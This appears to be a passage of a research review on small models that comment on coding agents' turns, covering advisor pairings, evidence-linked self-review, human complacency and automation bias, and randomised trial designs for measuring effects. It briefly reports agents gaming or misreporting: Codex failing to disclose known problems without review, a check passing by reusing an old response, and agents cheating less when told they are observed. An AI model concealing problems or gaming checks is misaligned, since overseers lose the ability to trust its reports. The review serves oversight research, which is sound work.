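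Even smaller models may be useful as gates. In *Learning When and How to Intervene*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters to check each of a coding agent's actions before it runs. The model can allow the action, hold it back with a short correction, or pause the agent to ask a person. They report gains in task completion of up to 14% on 50 coding tasks and up to 10% on 100 tasks with important details missing. Some of the benefit may come from stopping the action, which a remark can't do. Training had limited effect on unfamiliar records. On the 102 failed attempts collected for *TrajAudit*, the smaller model found the exact step that went wrong in 9.8% of cases, up from 3.9% without the training.

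### Why a large advisor's success does not carry over

Anthropic's advisor tool pairs models the other way round, with a small or mid-sized model doing the work and a larger one giving advice. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) reports that Sonnet 4.6 scored 2.7 percentage points higher on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of coding problems in nine languages, and cost 11.9% less per task when it could consult Opus 4.6. The comparison isn't entirely clean, because Sonnet used built-in reasoning when it worked alone, but with the advisor it had a special prompt and no built-in reasoning.

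Opus can help as an advisor because it may know or work out something that Sonnet, the agent, can't. Anthropic notes that the benefit shrinks as the agent's ability approaches the advisor's. A small commentator is less capable than the agent, so it has to help in some other way, such as noticing a mistake or reminding the agent of an instruction.

The advisor has two further advantages. It receives the agent's full transcript, while a commentator may get only a digest. The agent also decides when to consult it, so the agent can work uninterrupted when the next step is obvious. A small commentator could have both advantages, since neither depends on the advisor's size, but the result for Opus would still not show that the small model's advice was good.

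Anthropic's tool rejects any pairing in which the advisor is less capable than the agent. This product rule doesn't prove that weaker advisors fail, and the trained advisors described above suggest that they can succeed. But Anthropic's results don't support using an untrained Haiku to advise Opus.

### Reviews tied to evidence

A remark may be easier to act on if it comes with supporting evidence. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a review procedure of this kind for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Hooks start a review when a plan leaves an important choice open, or when the agent changes its approach or draws a conclusion from its results. A program without a language model sorts the record into actions and links each to its source. Codex then uses this record to review its own work.

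Sun and colleagues tried the procedure on five research tasks adapted from documented problems. Without it, Codex did not disclose the main problem in any of the five.

| Problem | What the review found | What happened next |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Unclear goal | The plan did not say whether accuracy or recall (the share of relevant cases found) mattered more | Codex asked the user, who chose accuracy |
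| Changed randomisation | Backup code used different random seeds | Codex told the user and restored the original seeds |
| Leaked data | Examples derived from the validation data had entered the training data | Codex told the user and kept the earlier version |
| Untested connection | A check of an outside service had passed by reusing an old response | Codex reported that the live connection was unverified |
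| Unequal comparison | The new method and the old one had different search budgets | Codex reported that the new method might not explain the whole gain |

In the first three cases, the review settled a decision or changed the work. In the last two, it changed only what Codex told the user, but that could still stop someone from relying on a false result.

These cases show that such a review can work, but they give little idea of how often it would. Each task contained a known problem, so the cases can't show how many needless interruptions the procedure would cause in sound work. They also can't separate the benefit of the organised evidence from the benefit of simply asking Codex to review its work. Codex reviewed its own work in these cases, without a second model of any size.

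Finding the right evidence is also hard. Sun and colleagues tested eight models on 100 real coding sessions, each with a decision the user later objected to. Even with the organised record, the best models identified at least one relevant piece of evidence in only 61% of sessions. A small model commenting from a digest would probably cite the wrong evidence fairly often.

### Which remarks are worth sending

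*RIPPLE* (2026), which trains a coding agent to criticise its own work, provides the clearest evidence that specific remarks work better than vague ones. One experiment restarted the agent from the same point in the same run and changed only the critique. The table shows how much each critique changed the share of runs that recovered within eight steps, compared with no critique.

| Critique | Change in recoveries, in percentage points |
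| :- | :- |
| Specific diagnosis and a way forward | +23.1 |
| Generic text of the same length and style | +2.2 |
| Advice in the wrong direction | −14.2 |

The generic critique served as a placebo and made little difference, so interrupting the agent with something that sounded like a review was not enough. Bad advice did real damage. If a commentator's advice had the same effects and it spoke only when a run was in trouble, it would help as long as more than about 38% of its remarks steered the agent in the right direction. It would need to be right more often if it also interrupted sound work. However, the critiques came from the agent itself, and an agent might respond differently to another model.

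Delaying the critique lowered performance by 16.9 points. Other evidence suggests that a remark at the end of a long turn may come too late. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,184 failed command-line runs, in which half had made their decisive error by step 7. Runs typically became unrecoverable around step 12, but the first visible sign of failure came only around step 16. In ordinary use the user can still ask the agent to redo the work, so a late remark still has some value, but by then the agent has wasted time and may have done damage.

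Vasudev and colleagues found that very early remarks can also do harm. The best time to comment is probably after the agent has shown its plan but before it has built much on it. Anthropic recommends consulting an advisor after the agent has read a few files and before it writes anything, and, on difficult tasks, again once the files are written and the tests have run. A commentator that reads only finished turns can comment only at the second of these points.

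Feedback that the agent can check also seems useful. In *ExecCritic* (2026), the feedback consists of new tests, and the success rate rose from 68.3% to 72.6% after the agent revised its work. The agent can run a test instead of deciding how far to trust the commentator. But generated tests can be wrong, and an agent that satisfies a wrong test may break correct code.

Quoting a mistake back to the agent may lead the agent to repeat it. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that small agents repeated a failed tool call word for word in 19% of cases after it appeared in their transcript, compared with none before. Most of the effect came from the presence of the call itself. The experiment used small agents and ordinary error messages, so a large agent may not react this way to a remark. Still, naming the file and line is probably safer than quoting the faulty command.

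Training the advisor has stronger support than attaching evidence to its remarks, because Gandhi and colleagues and Asawa and colleagues both compared advisors before and after training. The untrained advisors helped only slightly in the first case described above and lowered success in the second. A team that prompts an ordinary small model shouldn't expect the results of the trained versions.

The case for infrequent comments depends on how often the agent succeeds. When Vasudev and colleagues undid Qwen's actions at random, its success rate fell from 57% to 48% with interventions at a fifth of the steps, and to 42% at half of them. But undoing an action is more disruptive than commenting on it, and frequent advice helped the weak agents in experiments by Gandhi and colleagues. When the agent is strong, there is much more reason for a small model to comment only when it can identify a specific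 problem and show where it is.

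## What the comments do to the person who reads them

A remark can also improve the work by alerting the user to a problem, which they may then fix themselves or tell the agent to fix. How well this works depends on how carefully people already check an agent's work, and on whether having a commentator changes that.

### How developers check an agent's work

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company. The developers set limits on the agent in advance, planned the work with it and reviewed the result, but they rarely watched it work. The researchers suspect this was because the agents were given small tasks that finished quickly. A commentator that reads every turn would therefore read what hardly anyone else looks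 at, which is a good reason to want one.

The developers also took shortcuts when they reviewed the finished work. They assumed the agent had followed its plan, treated passing tests as proof the code was correct, and skimmed the output and summaries for anything odd. When they didn't know a library or programming language well, they tended to trust the agent, even though they were then least able to spot a mistake.

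One developer gave the same prompt to two different agents and felt more confident when their results were similar. A commentator that raises no objection could reassure people in the same way, though it does much less work than a second agent.

### Where people's checks stop

Dissanayake and colleagues show how such shortcuts can fail. Their 36 participants, mostly intermediate Python programmers, each did six tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct solution, one that failed the supplied checks, and one with a silent defect, meaning it passed the checks but broke a requirement. Participants were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

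In one task, the agent had to total each member's charges and subtract any refunds, but its code ignored refunds. Testing a charge with an equal refund would reveal the bug, because the total should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal it.

The 43 attempts in which the silent defect survived ended in different ways.

| What the participant did | Attempts |
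| :- | :- |
| Ran only the required check | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to "check" its code | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk that had nothing to do with the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |

In all but nine of these attempts, the participant never produced evidence of the defect. A remark might have helped in those attempts, but only if it was specific. A user who reads "no test includes a refund" knows what to try next, whereas "remember to check the edge cases" would probably lead to more of the general checks that had already failed.

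Some defects were much harder to find than others. Nine of 12 participants fixed the refund defect, but only one of 12 fixed a program that wrongly merged back-to-back classes in a timetable. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Beginners may benefit most from good comments, but they are probably also the least able to tell when a comment is wrong.

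After the first round, the participants saw how their three solutions had done. In the second round they fixed 18 of 35 silent defects, up from 10 of 36 in the first. They went beyond the required check no more often, but they recognised the defect in 19 attempts instead of 11. Everyone received the feedback, so practice could explain some of the improvement. If the feedback did help, a tool might improve people's checking by showing them errors they had recently missed. A commentator can't normally do this, because it gets no later information about which turns were bad.

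It was hard to tell careful participants from careless ones by how active they were. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, but they typed for a smaller share of the time when they recognised it. Their confidence didn't help much either, averaging 4.17 out of 5 in the first round and 4.09 in the second.

### Complacency, automation bias and alert fatigue

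Adding a commentator could make people's checking worse in three ways. Automation complacency means checking less because a system seems to be watching. Automation bias means following a system's advice against the evidence. Alert fatigue means ignoring warnings after too many false alarms. A user can become complacent without reading any remarks. The July observer, for example, reports only to the agent, but its user may still check less because it is there.

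In the circuit-board experiment by Cymek and colleagues, complacency was hard to see. The 42 participants, all students, searched images of circuit boards for defects, either alone or after a robot had marked the ones it found. The robot marked all 72 defects in the first three blocks of images, then missed 5 of the 24 in the last. Students who worked after the robot found fewer of these five than those working alone, but they searched for just as long, uncovered as much of each board, and rated their effort about as highly. The researchers think these students may have looked at the defects without taking them in. If so, a coding tool that measured how long a user spent on a file could easily miss complacency.

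The effect may be smaller with a less reliable partner. Cymek notes that in earlier experiments, people did not reduce their effort when their partner was moderately reliable, and sometimes worked harder when their partner was poor. This is reassuring only if people know that their partner is poor. Coding errors might not be discovered for weeks, so a user could keep trusting a commentator that misses most of them.

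Automation bias can be very large. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

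The effect on a programmer could be smaller, because a comment usually contains a claim the programmer can check, whereas the suggestion gave the radiologists a complete answer. The programmer can check a comment that a function never closes a file by reading the function. A claim that the code will fail when two users save at once is much harder to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. The programmer may also have to choose between two models when the agent has said that the work is fine and the commentator disagrees.

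Alert fatigue in coding is harder to demonstrate. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) found that 60% of valid comments from human reviewers led to code changes, compared with 0.9% to 19.2% of valid AI comments, depending on the tool. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), projects adopted 16.6% of the code changes that AI agents suggested, a significantly lower share than for human reviewers.

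Both papers studied comments on pull requests, and neither shows that false alarms were the reason. Developers may have thought the AI comments were correct but trivial. To test for alert fatigue, researchers would have to follow the same people and see whether they ignored more good warnings as the bad ones accumulated. A user could quickly get a poor impression, since at the 25% precision calculated earlier, there is a 42% chance that the first three flags they investigate will all be wrong.

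### Whether people trust a remark because it sounds good

Language models can write a confident, well-phrased explanation of almost anything. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether such explanations win more trust than they deserve. Each of the 125 participants judged eight AI answers to difficult science and mathematics problems, and half of the answers were wrong. The participants had finished high school but generally couldn't solve the problems themselves. The table shows how often they accepted answers with different kinds of explanation. The last column is calculated from the accuracy rates in the paper.

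| What people saw with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

The paper concludes that one-sided explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is correct, but its numbers support this only weakly. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of correct answers by 14 percentage points and of wrong ones by 5, so it seems to have helped people tell correct answers from wrong ones a little. Each group also judged only about a hundred wrong answers, so a difference of 5 points could easily be due to chance.

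None of these explanations was empty, so the experiment can't show whether any confident sentence would have worked as well. Palod and colleagues cite a closer test by Sharma and others, in which some explanations didn't reflect how the model had reached its answer. People who saw only one kind of explanation trusted the answers just as much when the explanations weren't genuine. But in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), explanations did not significantly increase trust in an AI's plans when the plans were equally correct. The paper suggests that people may have cared mainly about whether the plans were right.

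Praise from a commentator is much like a one-sided argument. A user who reads "lovely refactor, much cleaner now" has a reason to accept the turn but may not know whether the commentator looked for faults.

No experiment seems to have tested whether a personality makes such remarks more convincing. Users liked the `/buddy` creature, but that doesn't show that it caught any errors. Preferences about more serious tools are limited in the same way. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) reports that developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar generally preferred a tool that reviewed the code upfront to one that waited for questions, but not which tool helped them find more faults. Appeal still has some value, because developers have to read a remark before it can help them.

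### When a remark directs attention

People can't read everything an agent writes. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites studies of code repositories in which many agent-written pull requests received no human review. A remark that leads someone to the right function could make five minutes spent reviewing a large change far more useful.

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) shows both the promise and the risk of giving reviewers automated comments. In its experiment, 29 developers did 72 reviews of small programs with planted faults. They worked without help, with a review written by GPT-4, or with a review listing every planted fault, which the researchers presented as automatically generated.

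Developers given the complete list of planted faults usually reported them all. Those given GPT-4's review found a median of 50%, the same as those without help, even though the reviews contained 42% of the faults on average. They concentrated on the lines GPT-4 mentioned and found few other planted faults. They also reported more problems in total, an average of 11.8 compared with 7.7, but the extra ones were mostly minor. An automatic review can therefore direct attention very effectively, but it can also draw it away from serious faults that the review misses.

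Neither kind of automatic review saved time, because the developers had to check its claims against the code. Neither kind made them more confident in their reviews, which is evidence that automatic comments don't always make people overconfident. These developers read a long review of a finished program, so a single remark might influence them less. GPT-4 is also far behind current models. But *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) appears to rely on this same experiment when it warns against trusting AI reviews too much, so newer evidence may be scarce.

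Seeing that a second model is watching the agent might also keep people alert. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers told people that an AI had written the code. In one by Tang and others, as described by Rahman and colleagues, 28 students performed better and did more of some kinds of checking when they knew this. In a larger experiment by Singh and others, labelling the code as AI-written had no clear effect on whether 385 developers accepted a proposed change. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked engineers' eyes and found that they looked at labelled code for longer but didn't review it more thoroughly.

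Unlike a label, which is the same every time, a commentator can point to a real fault. That might make people more suspicious of the agent, which could be useful. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), an analysis of practitioners' online discussions, proposes that suspicion of AI code leads to slower but deeper and more effective reviews. However, Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants caught 39% of silent defects before they had seen a visible failure and 40% afterwards. Any extra alertness seems to have been brief, so people may soon stop noticing a commentator that is always on the screen.

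### What the interface can do

Nobody seems to have tested changes to the interface of a turn-by-turn commentator, but some ideas have support from other work.

The simplest change would be to show what the commentator examined. Unlike a small mark beside the turn, a short status line such as "read 12 of 15 tool calls; test output cut off" would let the reader tell whether the commentator had found nothing to report or had read only part of the turn.

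Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that tools could show what a passing check establishes and highlight requirements nobody has tested. Rahman and colleagues want tools to separate an AI's claims from evidence a person has checked, and to show what remains uncertain. Neither team tested its proposals. Rahman and colleagues base theirs on a survey of 239 practitioners, 43.9% of whom said they would block an AI-written pull request if they still had doubts, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. This suggests that many reviewers would use information about uncertainty, although people may be stricter when answering a survey than when reviewing code at the end of a working day.

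Attaching evidence to a remark has better support. According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than solving the problem alone, but can otherwise increase it. A remark about the refund defect should therefore include the line of code and an input that gives the wrong total, so that the user can run the code and check. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* found that developers acted more often on AI comments attached to a particular piece of code than on comments about a whole pull request. The two kinds of comment came from different tools, so placement may not be the only reason.

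A passing test is weaker evidence if the agent wrote the test. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that when an AI writes both the code and the tests, the user also has to check whether the tests capture what they wanted. They recommend evidence that people can read more easily, such as visual previews, but they don't evaluate this.

The interface could also hold back the remark until the user has looked at the code. Tufano and colleagues suggest this order for automatic reviews, and *Trusting the Tool* reports that asking people to decide before they see an AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance. Deciding first may also make people ignore good advice. Palod and colleagues cite work by Bo and others in which several methods reduced over-reliance without making people better at knowing when to rely on the AI. Waiting would not help a user who never looks at the code,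 and the agent might build on a mistake in the meantime.

In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, showing people arguments both for and against an answer worked best. They accepted more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw the answer alone. A commentator could do something similar in one sentence, such as "all the tests pass, but none of them includes a refund". The groups in that experiment were small and nobody was reading code, so comments of this kind would need their own test.

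## How to measure whether remarks change outcomes

Four easily collected measures can all rise while a commentator's remarks have no effect on outcomes: the number of remarks, how often a stronger model agrees with them, how users rate them, and how often the code changes afterwards. The published figures come from automated pull request reviewers, which read finished changes and often run on large models. These figures show how the measures can mislead, but they don't predict how a small commentator would score.

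### What the usual measures miss

Anthropic's Code Review sends a team of agents to examine each pull request. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that 54% of the company's pull requests now get substantive review comments, up from 16%. On changes of more than 1,000 lines, the reviewer finds something 84% of the time, with an average of 7.5 issues. An increase in comments is expected when an automatic reviewer reads nearly every pull request. A reviewer that objected to every change would reach 100%, so these rates don't show whether the comments change outcomes.

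Anthropic also reports that engineers mark fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. A low rate of complaints is weak evidence that comments are correct, because an engineer who ignores a finding may not bother to mark it. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, which covers 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects, found that about 85% of the conversations an AI reviewer started ended with its first comment. When the researchers examined 383 AI suggestions that developers had not adopted, the most common reason was that the suggestion was wrong (28.7%). The study covered different tools, so Anthropic's figure may still be accurate.

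Apollo Research compared its judges by their agreement with a stronger model. This is a reasonable test of whether a commentator recognises problems, but it can't show whether anyone acts on them, and it rewards a small model for sharing the large one's blind spots. OpenAI's recall test has a related limit, since a reviewer got no credit for finding a new bug. The test, described in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), measured how many known issues a reviewer found, using issues that an earlier model had raised and people had confirmed.

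Human judgment is also an imperfect standard for whether a comment is right. In a talk, Trębacz (2025) said that even very experienced engineers found it hard to judge comments on other people's code. She had sometimes dismissed a comment on her own code, then found after an hour's work that it was right.

User ratings can greatly overstate how much feedback improves the work. More than 80% of the reactions to OpenAI's reviewer are positive, but that counts only people who reacted. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) describes an experiment by Meyer and others in which students revised essays with either feedback from GPT-3.5 or only a general instruction to revise. The feedback improved the revisions by 0.19 standard deviations, a small effect, but raised the students' ratings of its usefulness by 1.19 standard deviations. The gap may be different for code.

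The share of comments followed by a code change is a closer measure of outcomes because it concerns the code. Published figures vary widely.

| Source | What it counted | AI comments | Human comments |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Trębacz and colleagues | Comments the author addressed with a code change, within OpenAI | 52.7% | Not reported |
| *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* | Comments at least partly addressed before the merge | 0.9% to 19.2%, depending on the tool | 60% |
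| *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* | Suggested code adopted and kept in the merged version | 16.6% | 56.5% |

OpenAI's reviewer can search the whole codebase and run code, and the company trained it for review, so it may well be better than the older tools in the independent studies. But Trębacz and colleagues don't explain how they decided that the code's author had addressed a comment, and the method affects the rate. In *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, developers addressed 19.2% of all the best tool's comments, but 25.7% of those specific enough to judge. (The paper's discussion describes the 19.2% as a share of valid comments, but its tables show otherwise.) In a hand-checked sample that included only files someone later changed, the rate for tools of this kind was 36%.

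The rate also depends on who receives the comments. In the same paper, developers with the least experience of a project acted on about 16% of valid AI comments, while those with the most experience acted on 3.3%. A team's rate could therefore rise after it hires newcomers, even if the reviewer hasn't changed.

Companies can also raise the rate by choosing easier issues to comment on. Atlassian's *What is Rovo Dev Code Reviews?* describes a reviewer that targets the issues developers most often act on, such as readability, bugs and maintainability. This makes sense for a product that needs willing users, but a commentator built the same way could raise its rate by suggesting better variable names and never mentioning a difficult bug.

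### Why a change after a comment proves little

Developers keep editing code while they wait for a review, so a change made after a remark may not be a response to it. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) cites research in which 10 to 22% of the changes made during review did not come from review feedback. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* reduces this problem by counting a suggestion as adopted only if the new code is closer to the suggestion than to the original. This excludes unrelated edits, but not corrections the developer would have made anyway. A coding agent might make such corrections even more often, since it may rerun its tests and find the problem itself.

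A comment can also have an effect without meeting the definition of a change. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* found that in 24% of the unadopted suggestions it examined, the developer had fixed the code differently, so those comments may still have been useful.

A remark can also change code without improving it. When developers adopted AI suggestions, the complexity of the code rose slightly on average, whereas human suggestions reduced it. AI suggestions also added more code, 0.24 lines each compared with 0.09 for human ones. These differences are tiny, and longer code isn't necessarily worse, but counting adoptions would treat a change that adds complexity as just as successful as one that reduces it.

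Trębacz and colleagues report seeing fewer merged pull requests that later need bug fixes, which they say is consistent with the reviewer catching errors. But they give no figures and no comparison group, and OpenAI's coding models were improving over the same period, which could also have reduced the number of fixes.

### Randomising the remarks

To learn what a remark changes, we need to know what would have happened without it. Comparing sessions with remarks to sessions without them would be misleading, because the commentator produces remarks when something looks wrong. Its remarks could help a lot and still appear mostly in sessions that end badly. The following experiment avoids this problem.

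1. The commentator reads every turn in every session, and the program saves whatever it wants to say.
2. The first time it wants to speak in a session, the program picks one of four conditions at random and keeps to it for the rest of the session.
3. Depending on the condition, the program delivers the commentator's remarks, withholds them, replaces each with a placebo remark, or replaces each with a generic "check your work".
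4. At the end, a script or a person who doesn't know the condition measures the result.

The comparison then includes only sessions in which the commentator produced a remark, so the groups differ only by chance and by what the program sent.

| Comparison | What the difference shows |
| :- | :- |
| Delivered and withheld | The full effect of sending the remarks, including any harm from interruption |
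| Delivered and placebo | Whether it matters what the remarks say about these particular turns |
| Delivered and "check your work" | Whether the remarks do better than a sentence that needs no model to write it |
| "Check your work" and withheld | Whether a reminder helps at the moments the commentator picks |
| Placebo and withheld | What an irrelevant message does by itself |

A fifth condition worth adding would send "check your work" after a random turn. If the reminder helps only when the commentator chooses the moment, the small model is useful for deciding when to interrupt, even if the content of its remarks adds nothing.

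*Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) shows how much the choice of comparison matters. İşcan took 290 problems that small code models had failed in eight attempts and gave the models four more attempts under various conditions. A solution counted as a success only if it passed tests that the model never saw. The paper reports the totals for two conditions, and the other two can be calculated from the differences it gives.

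| What the model saw before trying again | Problems solved, of 290 |
| :- | :- |
| Its failed code | 8 |
| Its failed code and generic bullet points | 11 |
| Its failed code and facts from running it | 26 |
| Only the original problem | 26 |

The facts more than tripled the number of successes compared with the failed code alone. They also did much better than the generic bullet points, so the models were using their content. But starting again with no feedback did just as well, perhaps because seeing the failed code had made the models worse. Someone who had tested only the first three conditions would have recommended the feedback. These models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and worked on short problems, so we can infer little about a modern coding agent from the numbers themselves.

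A good placebo is hard to write. Its length matters because *Feedback That Backfires* found that part of what looked like an effect of an error message's content came from its extra length. The placebo can be a real remark from another session, but if it names a file that doesn't exist in this one, the agent may waste time looking for it and the user will notice that something is broken. If the program swaps in a real file name, the placebo becomes a false accusation. Either mistake would make the real remarks look better by comparison, so it's worth keeping the condition that sends nothing.

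The researchers also need a rule for dangerous turns, because nobody should withhold a warning that the agent is about to publish a password just to keep the groups comparable. They could run the experiment on copies of real projects, or deliver all such warnings and exclude those sessions from the comparison. The program has to apply the exclusion rule before it picks the condition, or it will remove the worst sessions from some groups and not others.

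### Outcomes that talk can't improve

A remark can make a session look better by persuading whoever judges it, so the main outcomes should be ones that persuasive writing alone can't change.

Hidden tests are the simplest measure. Someone writes them from the original request before the session begins, and neither the agent nor the commentator can read them. They suit small tasks with clear requirements, but they will miss a confusing design or an unnecessary library.

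Researchers can also plant a known fault in the agent's work and record whether it is still there when someone approves the merge. Before the code reaches users, a script has to remove any planted faults that remain.

Later reverts and bug fixes are more realistic measures, but they are slow and need careful comparison. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) found that developers at one company followed their AI-labelled pull requests with a bug fix within a week 5.3 percentage points more often than their other pull requests. They also followed them with a new feature 4.8 points more often, which defects shouldn't cause, and the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant. The extra bug fixes therefore probably reflect more work rather than worse code. An experiment on remarks could also count new features to check whether a change in bug fixes only reflects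 a change in the amount of work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls for studies that follow AI-written pull requests after the merge and link what reviewers saw to later defects.

The person's own checking is harder to measure. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) uses human comments per thousand changed lines as a rough sign of attention. In open-source AI research projects, this rate had fallen by June 2026 to 36% of its early-2024 level for pull requests written with AI, and to 46% for the rest. A team that installed a commentator during those years and compared its reviews before and after could easily have blamed the commentator for this wider decline, which is another reason to randomise.

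A person's activity is also an unreliable guide to how carefully they check the work, as the experiments on complacency found. Whether their verdict was right is a better measure. Wang and colleagues propose measuring how often people judge an agent's work correctly, and hidden tests or planted faults can establish the right answer. Someone who accepts every result would score well when the agent is usually right, so researchers should report scores for sound and faulty work separately.

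Finally, the experiment should record time and cost, because a remark that prevents errors may still slow the work. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes randomised trials at Meta in which showing AI-written fixes to reviewers substantially slowed the review. Girish Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues (2026) recommend that randomised trials of code-review changes include guardrail metrics, which a change must not make worse. For a commentator, these could be the time to finish a task and the share of correct work that the agent breaks.

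### Effects that outlast a turn

The program could pick a new condition for each remark instead of keeping one for the whole session. Researchers in mobile health use this design, called a micro-randomised trial, to test phone messages that encourage healthy behaviour. The same person can be randomised hundreds or thousands of times, so a few people can provide a lot of data (Liao, Klasnja and colleagues, 2015, *Micro-Randomized Trials in mHealth*). *A Flexible Micro-Randomized Trial Design and Sample Size Considerations* (2022) extends the design to compare each type of message separately with no message, which an experiment with placebos and reminders needs to do.

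Randomly delivering or withholding each remark works best for measuring immediate effects. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2021) distinguishes proximal outcomes, which soon follow a message, from the distal outcomes that the messages aim to improve over time. For a commentator, a proximal outcome might be whether the agent corrects the flagged problem before the next turn ends. A distal outcome is whether the merged code contains fewer errors. If a session mixed delivered and withheld remarks, it would be hard to tell which remarks had affected the merged code.

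Remarks also affect later turns. Suppose the program delivers a remark about a missing test in turn 3 and withholds a similar one in turn 5. The agent may add the second test anyway because the first remark is still in its context. The withheld remark then seems unnecessary, so the experiment underestimates the benefit of remarks. Keeping each session in one condition prevents this.

Users remember remarks between sessions, so someone who gets three irrelevant placebo remarks on Monday may ignore a correct one on Tuesday. It may therefore be best to send placebo remarks only to the agent, which normally starts each session with no memory of the last one. When remarks go to people, each person could stay in one condition for several weeks.

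The experiment described so far cannot detect complacency, because every user has a commentator switched on. If its presence makes them all check less, every condition is affected equally and the comparisons between them don't show it. To detect it, the researchers have to randomly assign whole sessions, or preferably whole weeks, to have no commentator, and the users have to know when it is off. The table uses invented results.

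| What the user has | Sessions with a bad outcome |
| :- | :- |
| No commentator | 10% |
| A visible commentator whose remarks the program withholds | 11% |
| A working commentator | 9% |

Delivering the remarks lowers the rate of bad outcomes by two percentage points, from 11% to 9%. But having the commentator lowers it by only one point, from 10% to 9%, because its presence made users less careful. The two-point reduction is the right figure for deciding whether to send remarks once the commentator is installed, and the one-point reduction for deciding whether to install it. With slightly weaker remarks, the first experiment would still show a benefit even though users would be better off without the commentator.

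Ghosh found that telling an agent that something will read its work can reduce cheating even without any remarks, so the agents' instructions should mention the observer in all groups or in none.

### How many sessions it takes

Bad outcomes are fairly rare, so an experiment needs many sessions to detect a change in them. Researchers usually aim for 80% power at the 5% significance level. This means that if the remarks have an effect of the expected size, the experiment has an 80% chance of detecting it, and if they have no effect, it has a 5% chance of reporting one anyway. If *p* is the share of bad outcomes without the remarks and *q* the share with them, the number of sessions needed in each group is roughly

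7.85 × (*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)) / (*p* − *q*)².

To detect a fall from 10% to 8%, this gives 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.0736) / 0.0004, or about 3,200 sessions per group.

| Outcome | Without remarks | With remarks | Sessions per group |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Bad result | 10% | 9% | 13,500 |
| Bad result | 10% | 8% | 3,200 |
| Bad result | 10% | 5% | 430 |
| Planted fault survives | 60% | 50% | 385 |
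| Planted fault survives | 60% | 45% | 170 |

Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of sessions needed to detect it. Twenty developers who each run ten sessions a day would take 32 working days to produce 6,400 sessions, enough for two groups of 3,200. One developer would need more than two years, so an individual user can't tell from experience whether a commentator is reducing errors from 10% to 8%.

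The experiment needs fewer sessions if the analysis includes only those where the commentator produced a remark, whether or not it was delivered. Suppose it produces one in 20% of sessions, and without delivery, bad outcomes occur in 30% of those sessions and 5% of the others, or 10% overall. If delivering the remarks lowers the 30% to 20%, the overall rate falls to 8%. Detecting the fall from 30% to 20% takes about 290 sessions with remarks per group, which requires running about 1,450 sessions per group, compared with 3,200 to detect the fall in the overall rate. Measuring complacency still requires all the sessions, because the user may also check less when the commentator is silent.

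If the researchers treat three comparisons as equally important and tighten the significance level to allow for that, each group has to be about a third larger. Choosing one main comparison in advance avoids this increase. The study also needs more sessions if each developer stays in one group, because twenty sessions from one person provide less information than twenty from different people. If 5% of the variation in results comes from differences between developers and each developer contributes twenty sessions, the study needs nearly twice as many sessions.

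Experiments on the agent alone can be much smaller, because the agent can do each task both with and without remarks, as Vasudev and colleagues had it do when testing their critic. If remarks turn 3% of tasks from failure to success and 1% from success to failure, running about 780 tasks both ways would be enough to detect the same two-point gain. That takes 1,560 runs instead of 6,400. In practice it will take more, since an agent can fail a task once and pass it the next time by chance. Restarting both runs from the moment of the remark would reduce this problem.

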